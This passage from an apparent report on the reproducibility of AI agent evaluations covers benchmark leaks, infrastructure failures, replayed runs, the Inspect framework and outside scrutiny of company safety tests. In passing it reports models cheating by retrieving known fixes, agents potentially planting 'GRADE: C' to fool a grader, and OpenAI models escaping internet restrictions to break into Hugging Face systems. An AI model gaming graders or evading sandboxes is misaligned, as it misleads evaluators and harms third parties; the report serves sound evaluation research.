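Cursor also had an AI auditor read Opus 4.8's transcripts on SWE-bench Pro, and it judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. If the model could not have solved any of those tasks without retrieving the fix, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks itself. This supports the concern that counting every cheating run as a failure, as METR usually does, understates what a model can do.

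Cursor sells a coding tool and a model that compete with some of the products it tested, and it promotes its private benchmark as less vulnerable to leaks. But its own model's score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro. Gupta and colleagues also found the history leak in that benchmark's public containers and estimated that it raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because blocking the internet also stops an agent from reading documentation, as a programmer normally would. Some of the lost points may therefore come from losing the documentation rather than the answers. The model also cheated more often when Cursor's prompt told it to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their containers, but Cursor was using older copies.

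### Tasks that never ran properly

Some tasks produce no usable result because the infrastructure fails. Epoch AI gives the example of the 23 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI left out of its o3 and o4-mini evaluations. If a model solves 334 of the remaining 477, its reported score is 70.0%. Depending on how many of the missing problems it would have solved, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, a range wider than many gaps between leading models.

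Testers handle such failures differently. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent, whatever the cause. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, reports one score that includes infrastructure errors and another that leaves them out. The errors affected 2.5% to 5.5% of runs, depending on the model. *Accelerate Bench* excludes runs interrupted by outside failures but still grades those in which the agent used too much memory. This seems fair when an agent is wasteful, but a momentary spike in memory use can also crash a container, as it did under Anthropic's strict setting. A reader needs to know the number of crashes, their causes and the scoring rule to tell these cases apart.

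### What a report must state

These results suggest a minimum set of details for any report on an agent's performance:

- the guaranteed memory, kill limit, processor, time limit and number of tasks running at once
- whether each task started in a fresh sandbox, and which websites and files the agent could reach
- the scaffold's exact version, including its prompts, tools, retries and method of compaction
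- the limits on tokens, steps and attempts, and whether the score was still rising when the agent reached them
- the model version, provider, programming interface and reasoning setting
- the number of crashes and refusals, and how they affected the score

Scores can depend on the programming interface through which the harness sends requests to the model. According to Epoch AI, the company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a standard one.

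Teams need to record these details while the evaluation is running. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), some runs may have shared a container, which kept installed packages and temporary files from earlier runs. The team had not logged which container each run used, so nobody could later tell which results this might have affected.

Full disclosure lets readers see that two set-ups differ, but not how much the difference changes the score. Measuring that effect requires varying the setting and comparing the results, as Anthropic did with memory and AISI did with tokens.

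### From coding tests to safety tests

Much of this evidence comes from coding, where tests can grade thousands of attempts automatically. It should carry over fairly well to tests of hacking ability, where agents also write code and run commands in a sandbox. AISI's results show directly that budgets matter in hacking tests. Too little memory or too few tokens will usually make a model look less dangerous than it is. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a risk threshold.

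The results of safeguard tests also depend on the attacker's scaffold. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts built a custom scaffold to test GPT-5.5 that carried a successful bypass from one turn to the next. A test using only simple prompts could have missed how far such an attack would go.

The effect of changing the set-up is harder to predict in tests of how a model chooses to behave. The UniACE team moved Agent-SafetyBench, which measures how often agents act safely, into its framework and kept the original scoring method. The share of interactions in which Llama-3.1-70B acted safely fell from 31.2% to 21.0%, and the share for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 37.3% to 22.9%. The transcripts suggested that the new tool format let more actions go through, including unsafe ones that might previously have failed because of formatting errors. Both models are old, and the comparison has the same weaknesses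 as the team's other results, but it shows how a faulty scaffold could make a model look safer by preventing it from acting.

A better scaffold could also make a model behave more safely, for example by keeping the instruction "don't delete files" in the model's context throughout a long task. OpenAI leaves open how scaffolds affect tests of misaligned behaviour. None of the experiments on memory or token budgets measured such behaviour, so their results can't be used to correct scores on those tests.

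## Replaying recorded results

The experiments on memory, scaffolds and token budgets all used new agent runs. In two studies in October 2026, Ding and colleagues instead replayed work that agents had already finished. They fixed their methods, predictions and pass marks before collecting the main data, which kept them from picking a favourable analysis afterwards. In each study they looked for a specific problem and, as they had predicted, did not find it.

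### Grading without internet access

Cutting off the internet during grading keeps verdicts from depending on outside servers and stops agents from fetching the published fix. But some correct solutions download packages during the tests, and these would fail offline. The usual check is that the reference solution still passes offline and an empty submission still fails, but this doesn't cover other correct solutions, which may need different packages.

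Ding and colleagues took patches (saved code changes) that SWE-bench Pro's official tests had accepted. They graded each patch three times under each of three conditions:

- with a local copy of the packages it would normally download, to imitate the original grading
- with the benchmark's offline option, which only blocks the network
- offline, but with the packages that this particular patch had requested

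A patch counted as wrongly rejected if it passed every run under the first and third conditions, failed every run under the second, and left a network error in the log. This pattern would be evidence that the missing packages caused the failures.

They drew 312 patches from 120 tasks, and 281 qualified for the comparison. The offline option rejected none of them. However, the local copies covered only packages for the programming language Go, so only the 59 Go patches, from 25 tasks, tested that option. The other 222 patches were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and the three conditions were identical for them. Grading a patch nine times in the same way can expose a flaky test, but it can't show what happens when packages are missing.

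### What zero rejections can rule out

Suppose the offline option wrongly rejects a share p of such patches, independently of one another. The chance that all 59 pass is (1 − p)⁵⁹. If p is 1%, this happens 55% of the time, so a clean result would be unsurprising. If p is 3%, it still happens 17% of the time. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/59) ≈ 4.95%

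Dividing 3 by the number of patches gives nearly the same answer (3/59 is 5.1%). Ding and colleagues wanted to know whether the rejection rate reached 3%, and ruling that out would take 99 patches without a rejection. The other 222 of the 281 patches add no evidence because they faced no change that could have caused a rejection. Including them in the formula would misleadingly lower the limit to 1.1%.

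Even 4.95% may be too low, because patches for the same task often need the same packages and so aren't independent. Counting tasks instead of patches gives a limit of 11.3% on the share of tasks with a rejection. Even if all 91 Go tasks in the pool had qualified and none had produced a rejection, the limit would have been 3.24%.

Another 13 Go patches didn't qualify for the comparison, and some of these may be the ones most at risk of rejection. A patch failed the first condition if the local copy lacked a package it needed. Counting all 13 as rejections would raise the limit on the rejection rate to 27%.

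Ding and colleagues then extended the test to the remaining 63 Go tasks. Two patches each failed one of their three offline runs. The reference solution for one of those tasks crashed in the same way even with its packages available, so missing packages can't fully explain the failures. Under the rules set in advance, that crash made the entire extension inconclusive. They suggest screening out flaky tasks beforehand.

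### A cache built from the reference solution

A less drastic option is to block the internet but supply a cache of the packages that the reference solution needs. Lego-RL, a system for training coding agents, does this for some tasks. According to its documentation, if a correct fix needs a different version of a package, that version can't be downloaded.

Ding and colleagues reconstructed such a cache for 11 tasks whose reference solutions change the required packages. With the plain offline option, the reference solution failed on eight tasks. With the cache it passed on all 11, so the cache would have passed the usual check. But six of 15 accepted patches, which came from four different models, failed with the cache. All six passed once they had their own packages. On one task, patches from three models had each added a version of the semver package that the reference solution doesn't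 use.

Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because they were exposed to the problem, so 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. The result does show that a grader can pass every reference solution and still reject correct work. In training, such a grader would penalise a model for solving a task with different packages from the reference.

A team can look for this by replaying previously accepted solutions before it adopts a new grader. The replay takes computing time but no new human labels. The first study's main replay made 5,997 runs and used 94 hours of container time. The team should also check that wrong solutions still fail, which is harder to establish. Of 112 patches that the official tests had rejected, nine passed every run under every condition, and Ding and colleagues did not work out why.

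### Replaying a self-modifying agent's history

The second study used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions on SWE-bench Verified and builds on some of them. The archive holds 6,006 test results for 245 versions from the full system and two reduced variants, one without self-improvement and one without open-ended exploration. Ding and colleagues asked whether a replay would change which version of the full system was best or how the three systems ranked.

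They replayed 1,929 of the results six times each, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. For 23 of these results (1.2%), all six replays gave a different verdict from the archived one.

- Seven cases were on a task from which the benchmark's maintainers had since removed a required test.
- Nine were on tasks whose tests fetch a web page, which the isolated containers could not reach.
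- Seven were on one Django task, and the cause is unknown.

The Django patches passed all 42 replays on the first machine but failed all 42 when a co-author repeated the study on a second machine, with database errors like those in the original logs. Only two of the 1,929 cases varied between repeats under normal conditions on the first machine. Consistent repeats on one machine are therefore weak evidence that another machine will produce the same results. On the second machine, switching to newer, rebuilt container images changed the majority verdict in 16 cases. In eight of those, the version of the test-running software had also changed.

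Neither conclusion changed. The best version had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change to produce a tie. The changes that did occur cancelled out, so both totals stayed the same.

The ranking of the variants was less secure. The full system's best version solved 100 of 200 tasks (50%), and the best version without self-improvement solved 23 of 59 (39%). Seven more successes would have put the second variant ahead, at 30 of 59 (51%). The replay changed 23 verdicts, and the ranking held partly because none of them happened to belong to that variant.

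Decisions can be more stable than verdicts because they depend on the gap between two totals. A fault in a task's environment, such as an unreachable web page, may also affect several agents in the same way and leave the gap between them nearly unchanged. But if the best version had led by a single task, one changed verdict could have produced a tie. Ding and colleagues knew the margins before they began, and their result provides little evidence about close contests.

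It also does not show what the agent would do in a fresh run. The replay matched about 99% of the archived verdicts, but in the study described earlier, two fresh runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Pro agreed on only 80% to 88% of tasks. The agents and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that most of the variation arises while the agent is working, before grading.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test results to decide which versions to develop, so a changed verdict early on might have led to different descendants. Ding and colleagues could not reconstruct these choices. Of 89 versions that the system kept, 38 had fewer early successes than the published code requires for further testing.

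### What has to be saved

Ding and colleagues could do all this only because others had saved the patches, logs and verdicts, and because the tests and container images were still available. The Darwin Gödel Machine removes an agent's changes to test files before grading, so replaying the patches as saved would have tested different code from what was originally graded. Ding and colleagues caught this by comparing file sizes and checksums.

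Old logs can also become unreadable. A newer version of SWE-bench's grader found no usable results in any of the 6,006 logs because they lacked the markers it requires around the test output. After Ding and colleagues added the markers, every verdict matched the older grader's.

Most published work preserves far less. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) argue in *Rollout Cards* that the unit of reproducibility should be the record of a run, which they call a rollout, rather than the score. They inspected the code of 50 popular public projects for testing or training agents. None reported, alongside the headline score, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. Most dropped such runs without a visible count. Others included them in the score or logged them where a reader of the score wouldn't see them.

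They also listed 37 cases in which two conventions gave different values for success, cost or time. In one well-known case, LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU with one team's code and 48.8 with another's. The two programs also worded the prompts differently, which can change the model's answers, so saved answers from one program would not fully explain the other's score.

Masters and colleagues got cleaner evidence in a separate experiment, where they kept the saved outputs fixed and changed only the scoring rule. Scores moved by up to 20.9 points, on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, where the pass rate was 34.2% or 13.3% depending on what counted as a pass. On τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking when the grader changed.

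They ask authors to publish a "rollout card" with each result, containing:

- the full record of every run, including the task, the agent's actions, what the environment returned, the files produced, the timing and any failure
- the rule that turned those records into each score, with its code or version
- a list of what each score left out, such as excluded runs and unused data
- any limits on what the authors can release, and the reason for them

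Such records let other researchers investigate questions that the original researchers did not. Masters and colleagues reanalysed published runs from a safety benchmark called GAP, without rerunning any agents, and found that 20.6% of the responses it had certified as safe included forbidden tool calls.

A rollout card can't always be complete. Records of hacking tests, for example, may contain working attacks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a proposal from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators state their aims and methods clearly but withhold sensitive datasets. Masters and colleagues allow for redacted cards, and even for cards that only describe the runs, though a reader can only use a card of that last kind to learn what is missing, not to grade the work again.

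A replay needs the tests and the environment as well as the run record. A container image's name may not be enough to identify it, since maintainers can reuse the name for a new image. In August 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers did this for all 200 images labelled "latest" for the second study's tasks. Ding and colleagues avoided the problem by recording an identifier tied to each image's exact contents.

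### Several institutes, the same tests

Shared records have also helped government institutes explain why they got different scores from the same model. In November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) describes the exercise in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

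One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples, and the US and Singapore used the same eight, yet the results differed by more than 5 points. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their programs extracted the answers and how long they let the model reason. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US result of 96.4% and the UK's 94.8%. Since 89.9% is a believable score, Singapore might not have noticed the problem by itself.

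On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the UK measured 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. This time the cause was a deliberate difference in prompting. The US asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions, though Singapore also gave the model four examples and the UK gave none. Fixing bugs could not reconcile these scores, because the three countries used different amounts of elicitation.

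For the next exercise, in February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on the prompts for its hacking tests in advance. This shortened the review of the results, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). In the third exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office started from the same settings in Inspect and then varied one at a time (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

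They used their saved runs to estimate the effect of smaller token budgets without running the agents again. They counted a run as a success at a given budget only if it had originally succeeded and had used no more tokens than that. Both models, which were open and fairly weak, gained little beyond 1 million tokens. The method assumes that an agent works the same way whatever its budget, and it can't be used to estimate results for budgets larger than the original.

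The transcripts also exposed faults in the tasks. One task instructed the agent to use `encrypt.txt`, but the file was named `encrypt.py`, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. When every institute uses the same set-up, differing scores are unlikely to reveal such an error because all of them inherit it. The separate programs in the first exercise did make faults visible this way.

Readers can also use detailed results to catch mistakes in the written conclusions. In the analysis by Seah and colleagues, higher temperatures hurt model E and had little effect on model F, but the closing recommendations swap the two.

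The number of institutes taking part overstates how many independent checks took place. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the network's ten members did in all three exercises, based on published accounts. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, but Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them.

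## Organisations that replaced their own harness with a shared framework

The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office all started from the same Inspect settings for their third joint exercise. METR and Apollo Research, which both test advanced AI models, have gone further and replaced their own harnesses with Inspect. METR also ran several models in both its old harness and Inspect, which is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between a homegrown harness and a shared framework.

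### How Inspect works

The UK AI Security Institute develops Inspect with Meridian Labs. Each evaluation combines three parts:

- The dataset holds the problems, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for grading it).
- The solver produces an answer. It can be a single call to a model or an agent that uses tools over many turns, so the scaffold belongs here.
- The scorer judges the answer by matching text, asking a grading model or running the author's own code.

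A team can change one part and keep the others, for example to give a new agent the same problems and grading.

If an agent needs to run commands, Inspect gives each problem its own sandbox. Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The institute has helped Apollo Research, METR and the US government's testing centre adopt its sandboxing tools. The "epochs" setting repeats every problem a chosen number of times, and the institute's *Scoring Metrics* guide shows how to report both the average and pass@5 from the same five repeats. Every evaluation produces a log, even if an error stops it early.

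EleutherAI, a research group, built a shared framework called the Language Model Evaluation Harness. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) draws on three years of experience to describe the problems that motivated it: scores change with the details of the set-up, methods are hard to compare fairly, and many results are neither transparent nor reproducible. LLaMA-65B, for example, has two very different scores on MMLU. EleutherAI wanted people outside the original team to be able to reproduce results and add their own tests.

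### Rebuilding the afternoon script

The engineer who wrote the afternoon script could rebuild it in Inspect in under 20 lines. Apart from the lines that import Inspect's components, the code is:

```python
@task
def coding():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("problems.json"),
        solver=react(tools=[bash()]),
        scorer=model_graded_qa(
            model_role=ModelRole("grader", required=True)
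        ),
        sandbox="docker",
        epochs=5,
    )
```

The file `problems.json` holds all 50 problems, and `react` is Inspect's ready-made agent. The engineer names the model under test and the grading model when starting the run. Setting `required=True` causes an error if the engineer forgets to name the grader, because otherwise the model under test would grade its own work.

Moving to a shared framework removes some of the old faults. Each problem has its own sandbox, so a half-installed package from problem 3 can no longer break problem 9. The code also no longer searches the grader's reply for "yes". The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* guide explains that the default instructions ask the grader to reason first and finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. The code reads only the last grade, so an agent can't pass by planting "GRADE: C" in its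 answer for the grader to repeat.

If the grader's verdict is unreadable, the problem counts as unscored and is excluded from the average. The institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four problems: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error during scoring and one unreadable verdict. The accuracy is 1/2, because only two problems have a verdict. If the error had instead interrupted the agent, an optional setting could have allowed the agent's unfinished work to be graded, and a failing grade would have made the accuracy 1/3.

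By default, the first error stops the run, so the engineer can't overlook it. An engineer who lets the run continue still has to decide how to treat crashes, but the log records each error, so a reader can calculate the score either way.

The framework doesn't prevent several other faults, but its log makes them visible. The engineer could still draw 20 problems at random without a seed, but the log lists the problems in the dataset and the shuffle setting. According to the institute's *inspect_ai.log* reference, the log also records the model settings the user specified, the software package versions and the exact version of the evaluation code, and flags any changes the engineer had not yet saved to the project's history. If nobody chose a temperature, however, the provider's default applies, and that default can change. According to the institute's *Log Files* guide, if a reviewer later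 corrects a verdict, the log can keep both the original and new scores, with the reviewer's name and reason.

Regrading the saved work may still give different verdicts. The grader runs at the provider's default temperature unless the engineer sets one, so borderline grades can change. Inspect's default prompts also put a fresh random code on the markers around the agent's answer, to stop the agent from forging a marker and passing off its own text as instructions to the grader. Because this makes each grading prompt slightly different, exact repetition can't be guaranteed.

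Using Inspect does not improve the 50 problems. If a problem is impossible, the agent will fail it in all five repeats. If the target is only "the code should work well", the grading model still has no clear criterion to apply, as in the original script.

The rebuilt script also has a new fault that is easy to miss. By default, the grading model receives the problem, the target and the agent's final answer, but not the files in the sandbox. If the agent edits a file and submits "I have fixed the bug", the model grades only that sentence. A better scorer would run tests in the sandbox, which Inspect allows, but the engineer has to write the tests.

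According to the institute's *Sandboxing* guide, the standard configuration blocks network access, but a custom configuration replaces it entirely. A custom file that sets only a memory limit would therefore give the agent internet access, which might let it find published solutions. The standard container image can also change when its publisher updates it, unless the evaluation's author pins an exact version.

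### Why Apollo Research switched

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the organisation dropped the framework it had developed over the previous year and used for tens of thousands of test items. Apollo saw little sense in every team separately solving problems such as large-scale runs and secure sandboxes. It had also found porting its evaluations to its partners' frameworks "quite painful". A common framework would make it easier to share evaluations and to discuss methods by comparing code.

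Apollo also saw reasons to keep its own framework:

- It would lose control over design. Its own framework prioritised type safety, which helps catch code that passes the wrong kind of data from one part to another, and Inspect did not.
- A library that serves everyone could be more complex and harder to debug than one built for Apollo's needs.
- New features would depend on outside maintainers with other priorities.
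- Moving the existing evaluations might take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

Apollo decided to replace its own harness with Inspect after a three-month trial. It ran into various problems but judged that none was fundamental. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and added many requested features by the next morning. Apollo also expected them to build features that would have taken Apollo months to build itself.

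Apollo's reasons for switching were mostly about maintenance work and collaboration. It reported no wrong scores from its old framework and published no comparison of scores between the two. Its decision is good evidence that maintaining a private framework takes a lot of work, but weak evidence that the private framework was unreliable. The old framework also had a type-safety safeguard that the shared one lacked. Apollo's good experience with the shared framework depended partly on responsive developers whose needs overlapped with its own, so a smaller team with unusual requirements might wait longer for help.

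### METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect

In 2023, METR developed a system called Vivaria for its own evaluations. Vivaria is open source, and its website now recommends Inspect for new projects.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports new time-horizon estimates. Since its previous estimates, METR had moved from Vivaria to Inspect and revised its task collection, which grew from 170 to 228 tasks. To separate the effects of these changes, it ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. The table shows the estimated time horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

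| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) |

Three estimates fell and two rose. The largest changes were a 35% fall for GPT-4o and a 34% rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the geometric mean change was a fall of about 6%.

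All the new estimates lie well within the old intervals, but this is a weak test of whether the two systems agree. The intervals include uncertainty about which tasks METR happened to choose, and that uncertainty is irrelevant when both systems run the same tasks. METR therefore also compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. If the systems were equivalent for all five models, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least two significant results would be

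1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 2%

so at least some of the difference is probably real. METR's explanation is that these two models were sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold drew slightly stronger performance from them. In other words, the difference may come from the agent's instructions and tools rather than from the code that runs and grades the tasks.

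The time horizon alone can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose by 42 minutes, but its task scores did not differ significantly. The original collection had only 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, so a few changed results on those could probably move the estimate a lot.

METR then ran three models on the revised tasks in both systems, and the results were almost the same: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. For o3, this gives four estimates:

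| o3's time horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Revised tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the original tasks and raised it by 3 on the revised ones. Revising the tasks raised it by 22 minutes in Vivaria and by 41 in Inspect. This fits METR's conclusion that the overall changes in its estimates came mostly from the tasks and random variation between runs, and relatively little from the move to Inspect. Some of the overall changes were large, with GPT-5's estimate rising from 138 to 214 minutes and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 falling from 8.5 to 3.6.

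The comparison suggests that METR's earlier results did not depend heavily on a quirk of Vivaria. It also shows that a homegrown harness can give much the same scores as a shared framework. But METR specialises in evaluation, reads transcripts for signs of cheating and had published its code, so its experience does not imply that a quickly written script nobody else has read would do as well.

Agreement between the two systems also doesn't prove that either score is right, because a faulty task would usually give the same wrong result in both. While revising its tasks, METR removed 15 and updated 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring code had errors. METR didn't find that Inspect measured ability better, and for GPT-4o and o3 the homegrown system came slightly closer to the strongest performance the models could give.

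The move also interrupted METR's historical record, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It skipped some because they were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Others were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR therefore had to combine its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones to show the trend since 2019. A team that plans to switch frameworks should run the old and new ones in parallel for a while, before providers withdraw the older models.

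### What the Inspect Evals maintainers found

Even with a good framework, someone has to write each evaluation correctly. Inspect Evals, the public collection that Abbas and colleagues maintained, had grown to more than 70 evaluations by July 2025. Volunteers ported many of them from published benchmarks. Abbas and colleagues organised the volunteers into five-week groups, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. Volunteers wrote a plan for review before coding, then checked each other's work in pairs. Maintainers or reviewers read the logs to confirm that a strong model or a person could complete the problems, since a broken tool can make a capable model fail.

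Contributors also ran leading models and compared the scores with those from the original code. They had to investigate any gap of more than 5%. Gaps this large were fairly common because benchmark authors often leave out details such as the temperature. Some of the original code also had bugs, so even a port that matched it perfectly could be wrong.

To limit cost, contributors often tested only 10% to 20% of the problems or spent at most $100, which made the comparison less reliable. Suppose a model truly scores 70% on a large benchmark, and a contributor tests a perfect port on 100 random questions. The measured score will be more than 5 points off roughly one time in five. A port with a bug that lowers the score by exactly 5 points will pass the check about half the time.

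A small check on a port of RExBench, which asks agents to extend existing AI research, shows the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* list gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in the port and the original. On one of the two tasks, the model scored 100% in the port and 66.67% in the original. Each score comes from three runs, so the gap is a single failed run.

Users found problems that the reviews had missed. In *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding proposal on Manifund, the maintainers summarised feedback from six staff at the UK AI Security Institute and two at its US counterpart, along with earlier interviews. Some evaluations crashed. Others failed silently, for instance because of a badly configured tool or undetected cheating. A new version of Hugging Face's software broke some evaluations, and other updates could change how an evaluation behaved without anyone noticing. Because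 users did not fully trust the code, they repeated the quality checks themselves, which cancels part of the saving Apollo hoped for.

The maintainers were asking for money, so they had a reason to stress how much work remained. They had asked the UK AI Security Institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. Their complaints are more believable, though, because publicising faults in their own collection could make them look bad.

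Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* addresses several mistakes found in quickly written evaluation scripts. It recommends pinning the dataset version, setting seeds for shuffling and testing the scoring code with a solver that always gives the right answer. It also recommends checking a model grader against 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger grader before using it to compare systems. Ordinary error bars would not reveal a consistent bias in the grader.

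A score from before a bug fix may not be comparable with one from after it, so Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* policy gives each evaluation a number and a letter, such as 2-A. The number rises when a change to the data, prompts or scoring could affect results, and the letter advances when a change could break other people's code. Scores from versions 2-A and 2-B should therefore be comparable, but scores from 1-A and 2-A should not be compared directly. One sample entry in Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* describes a fix to how StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, selects its grading model.

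As Inspect Evals grew, its maintainers decided that ensuring quality and compatibility in a single package was "not sustainable", according to *About the Register*. Since 8 May 2026, they have accepted no code for new evaluations. Authors keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. According to the user guide, each entry refers to one exact version of the code, and whoever submits an update vouches for that version. The maintainers no longer enforce their old quality checklist, according to the *Technical Contribution Guide*, though authors can still use it to review their own work.

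The register makes evaluations easy to find and run, but their quality again depends mainly on whoever wrote them. An evaluation can use Inspect's sandboxes and logs and still have grading code as crude as a search for "yes". By the November release, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the maintainers accepted changes to existing code only from approved contributors and asked everyone else to report faults by uploading logs.

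Shared code can also spread mistakes, as Abbas and colleagues warn. The UK AI Security Institute's release notes for Inspect, for example, list fixes for damaged logs that looked empty and for a conversion tool that dropped some combined scores. A team with its own framework would have avoided those bugs, but it would have had to find its own bugs without help from other users.

Errors in the evaluations can spread in the same way. An engineer at the UK AI Security Institute said in the funding proposal that the US testing centre had based its version of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, on the one in Inspect Evals. If the two governments' testers got the same Cybench score, a bug in their shared code could be the reason.

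## What outsiders can check in a company's safety evaluation

Anyone can download the version of Cybench in Inspect Evals, read its code and run it on a model. Companies rarely open their own safety tests this way. An outsider who doubts a result usually lacks something needed to re-run the test, such as the model, the tasks, the settings or the computers.

### Why outsiders can't simply re-run the tests

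The evaluated model may no longer be available. When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because providers had withdrawn some of the others. Some model versions never become public. In 2026, OpenAI models got around internet restrictions during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that even these investigators could not query the model involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

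The company may have tested a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, which makes sense if the aim is to learn what the model can do, since refusals hide its abilities. METR and SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, have both tested such variants, but the public gets the version with safeguards. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the public version refuses 30% of them, easy and hard alike. An outsider would measure 42%. They could explain part of the gap by counting the refusals, but they couldn't tell which of the refused tasks the model could have solved.

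There are two good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Some tasks are hazardous, such as detailed questions about biological weapons, and any published task can leak into the training data of later models. Because of this leakage, OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks, and its internal replacement for ExploitBench fits that advice. Keeping tasks private can therefore make a score more valid but also harder for outsiders to check.

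Outsiders also need the settings, the grader's prompts and the transcripts. OpenAI gives its outside evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models. A tester without that guidance may get a lower score and not know why.

Evaluators don't always publish these details either. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code, as Cotra acknowledges in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). The prompts matter because there was too much material for people to read. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Those agents did much the same job as model graders, and nobody else can repeat their grading without the prompts.

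The last obstacle is hardware. A developer can reserve machines for a test and run the slower routines that make a model's output repeatable, but an outsider usually has to share a server with other customers and so can't repeat the test exactly. This probably affects the overall score less than the other obstacles do. Cost may be a bigger problem. AI companies have given METR tokens for its evaluations, but most outsiders have to pay for theirs.

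Open models avoid some of these obstacles, but the strongest models are not open. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes could compare their results on Llama-3.1 405B because Meta had released the model's weights.

### Results without a pass mark

By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were publishing reports on whether their models had dangerous capabilities. Critics argued that the results mostly didn't support the companies' conclusions. One complaint was that the reports didn't explain how a score led to a verdict.

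OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but could not yet do so. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind did not say this for its biological and hacking tests either, although its hacking scores were low enough to make its conclusion about hacking plausible. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, so readers could tell that Opus 4 did well but could not work out its exact result.

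An outsider could have reproduced o3's four scores and still not known whether they were low enough, because OpenAI had not said how low they needed to be. Without a stated threshold, a score can't count against the claim it is meant to support. The companies may have had good reasons that they didn't publish, but readers can't assess those.

The critics also complained that the companies did too little to draw out their models' abilities. The critics acknowledged that they had hand-picked their examples, because too little information was public for a systematic review.

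### When outsiders ran the tests themselves

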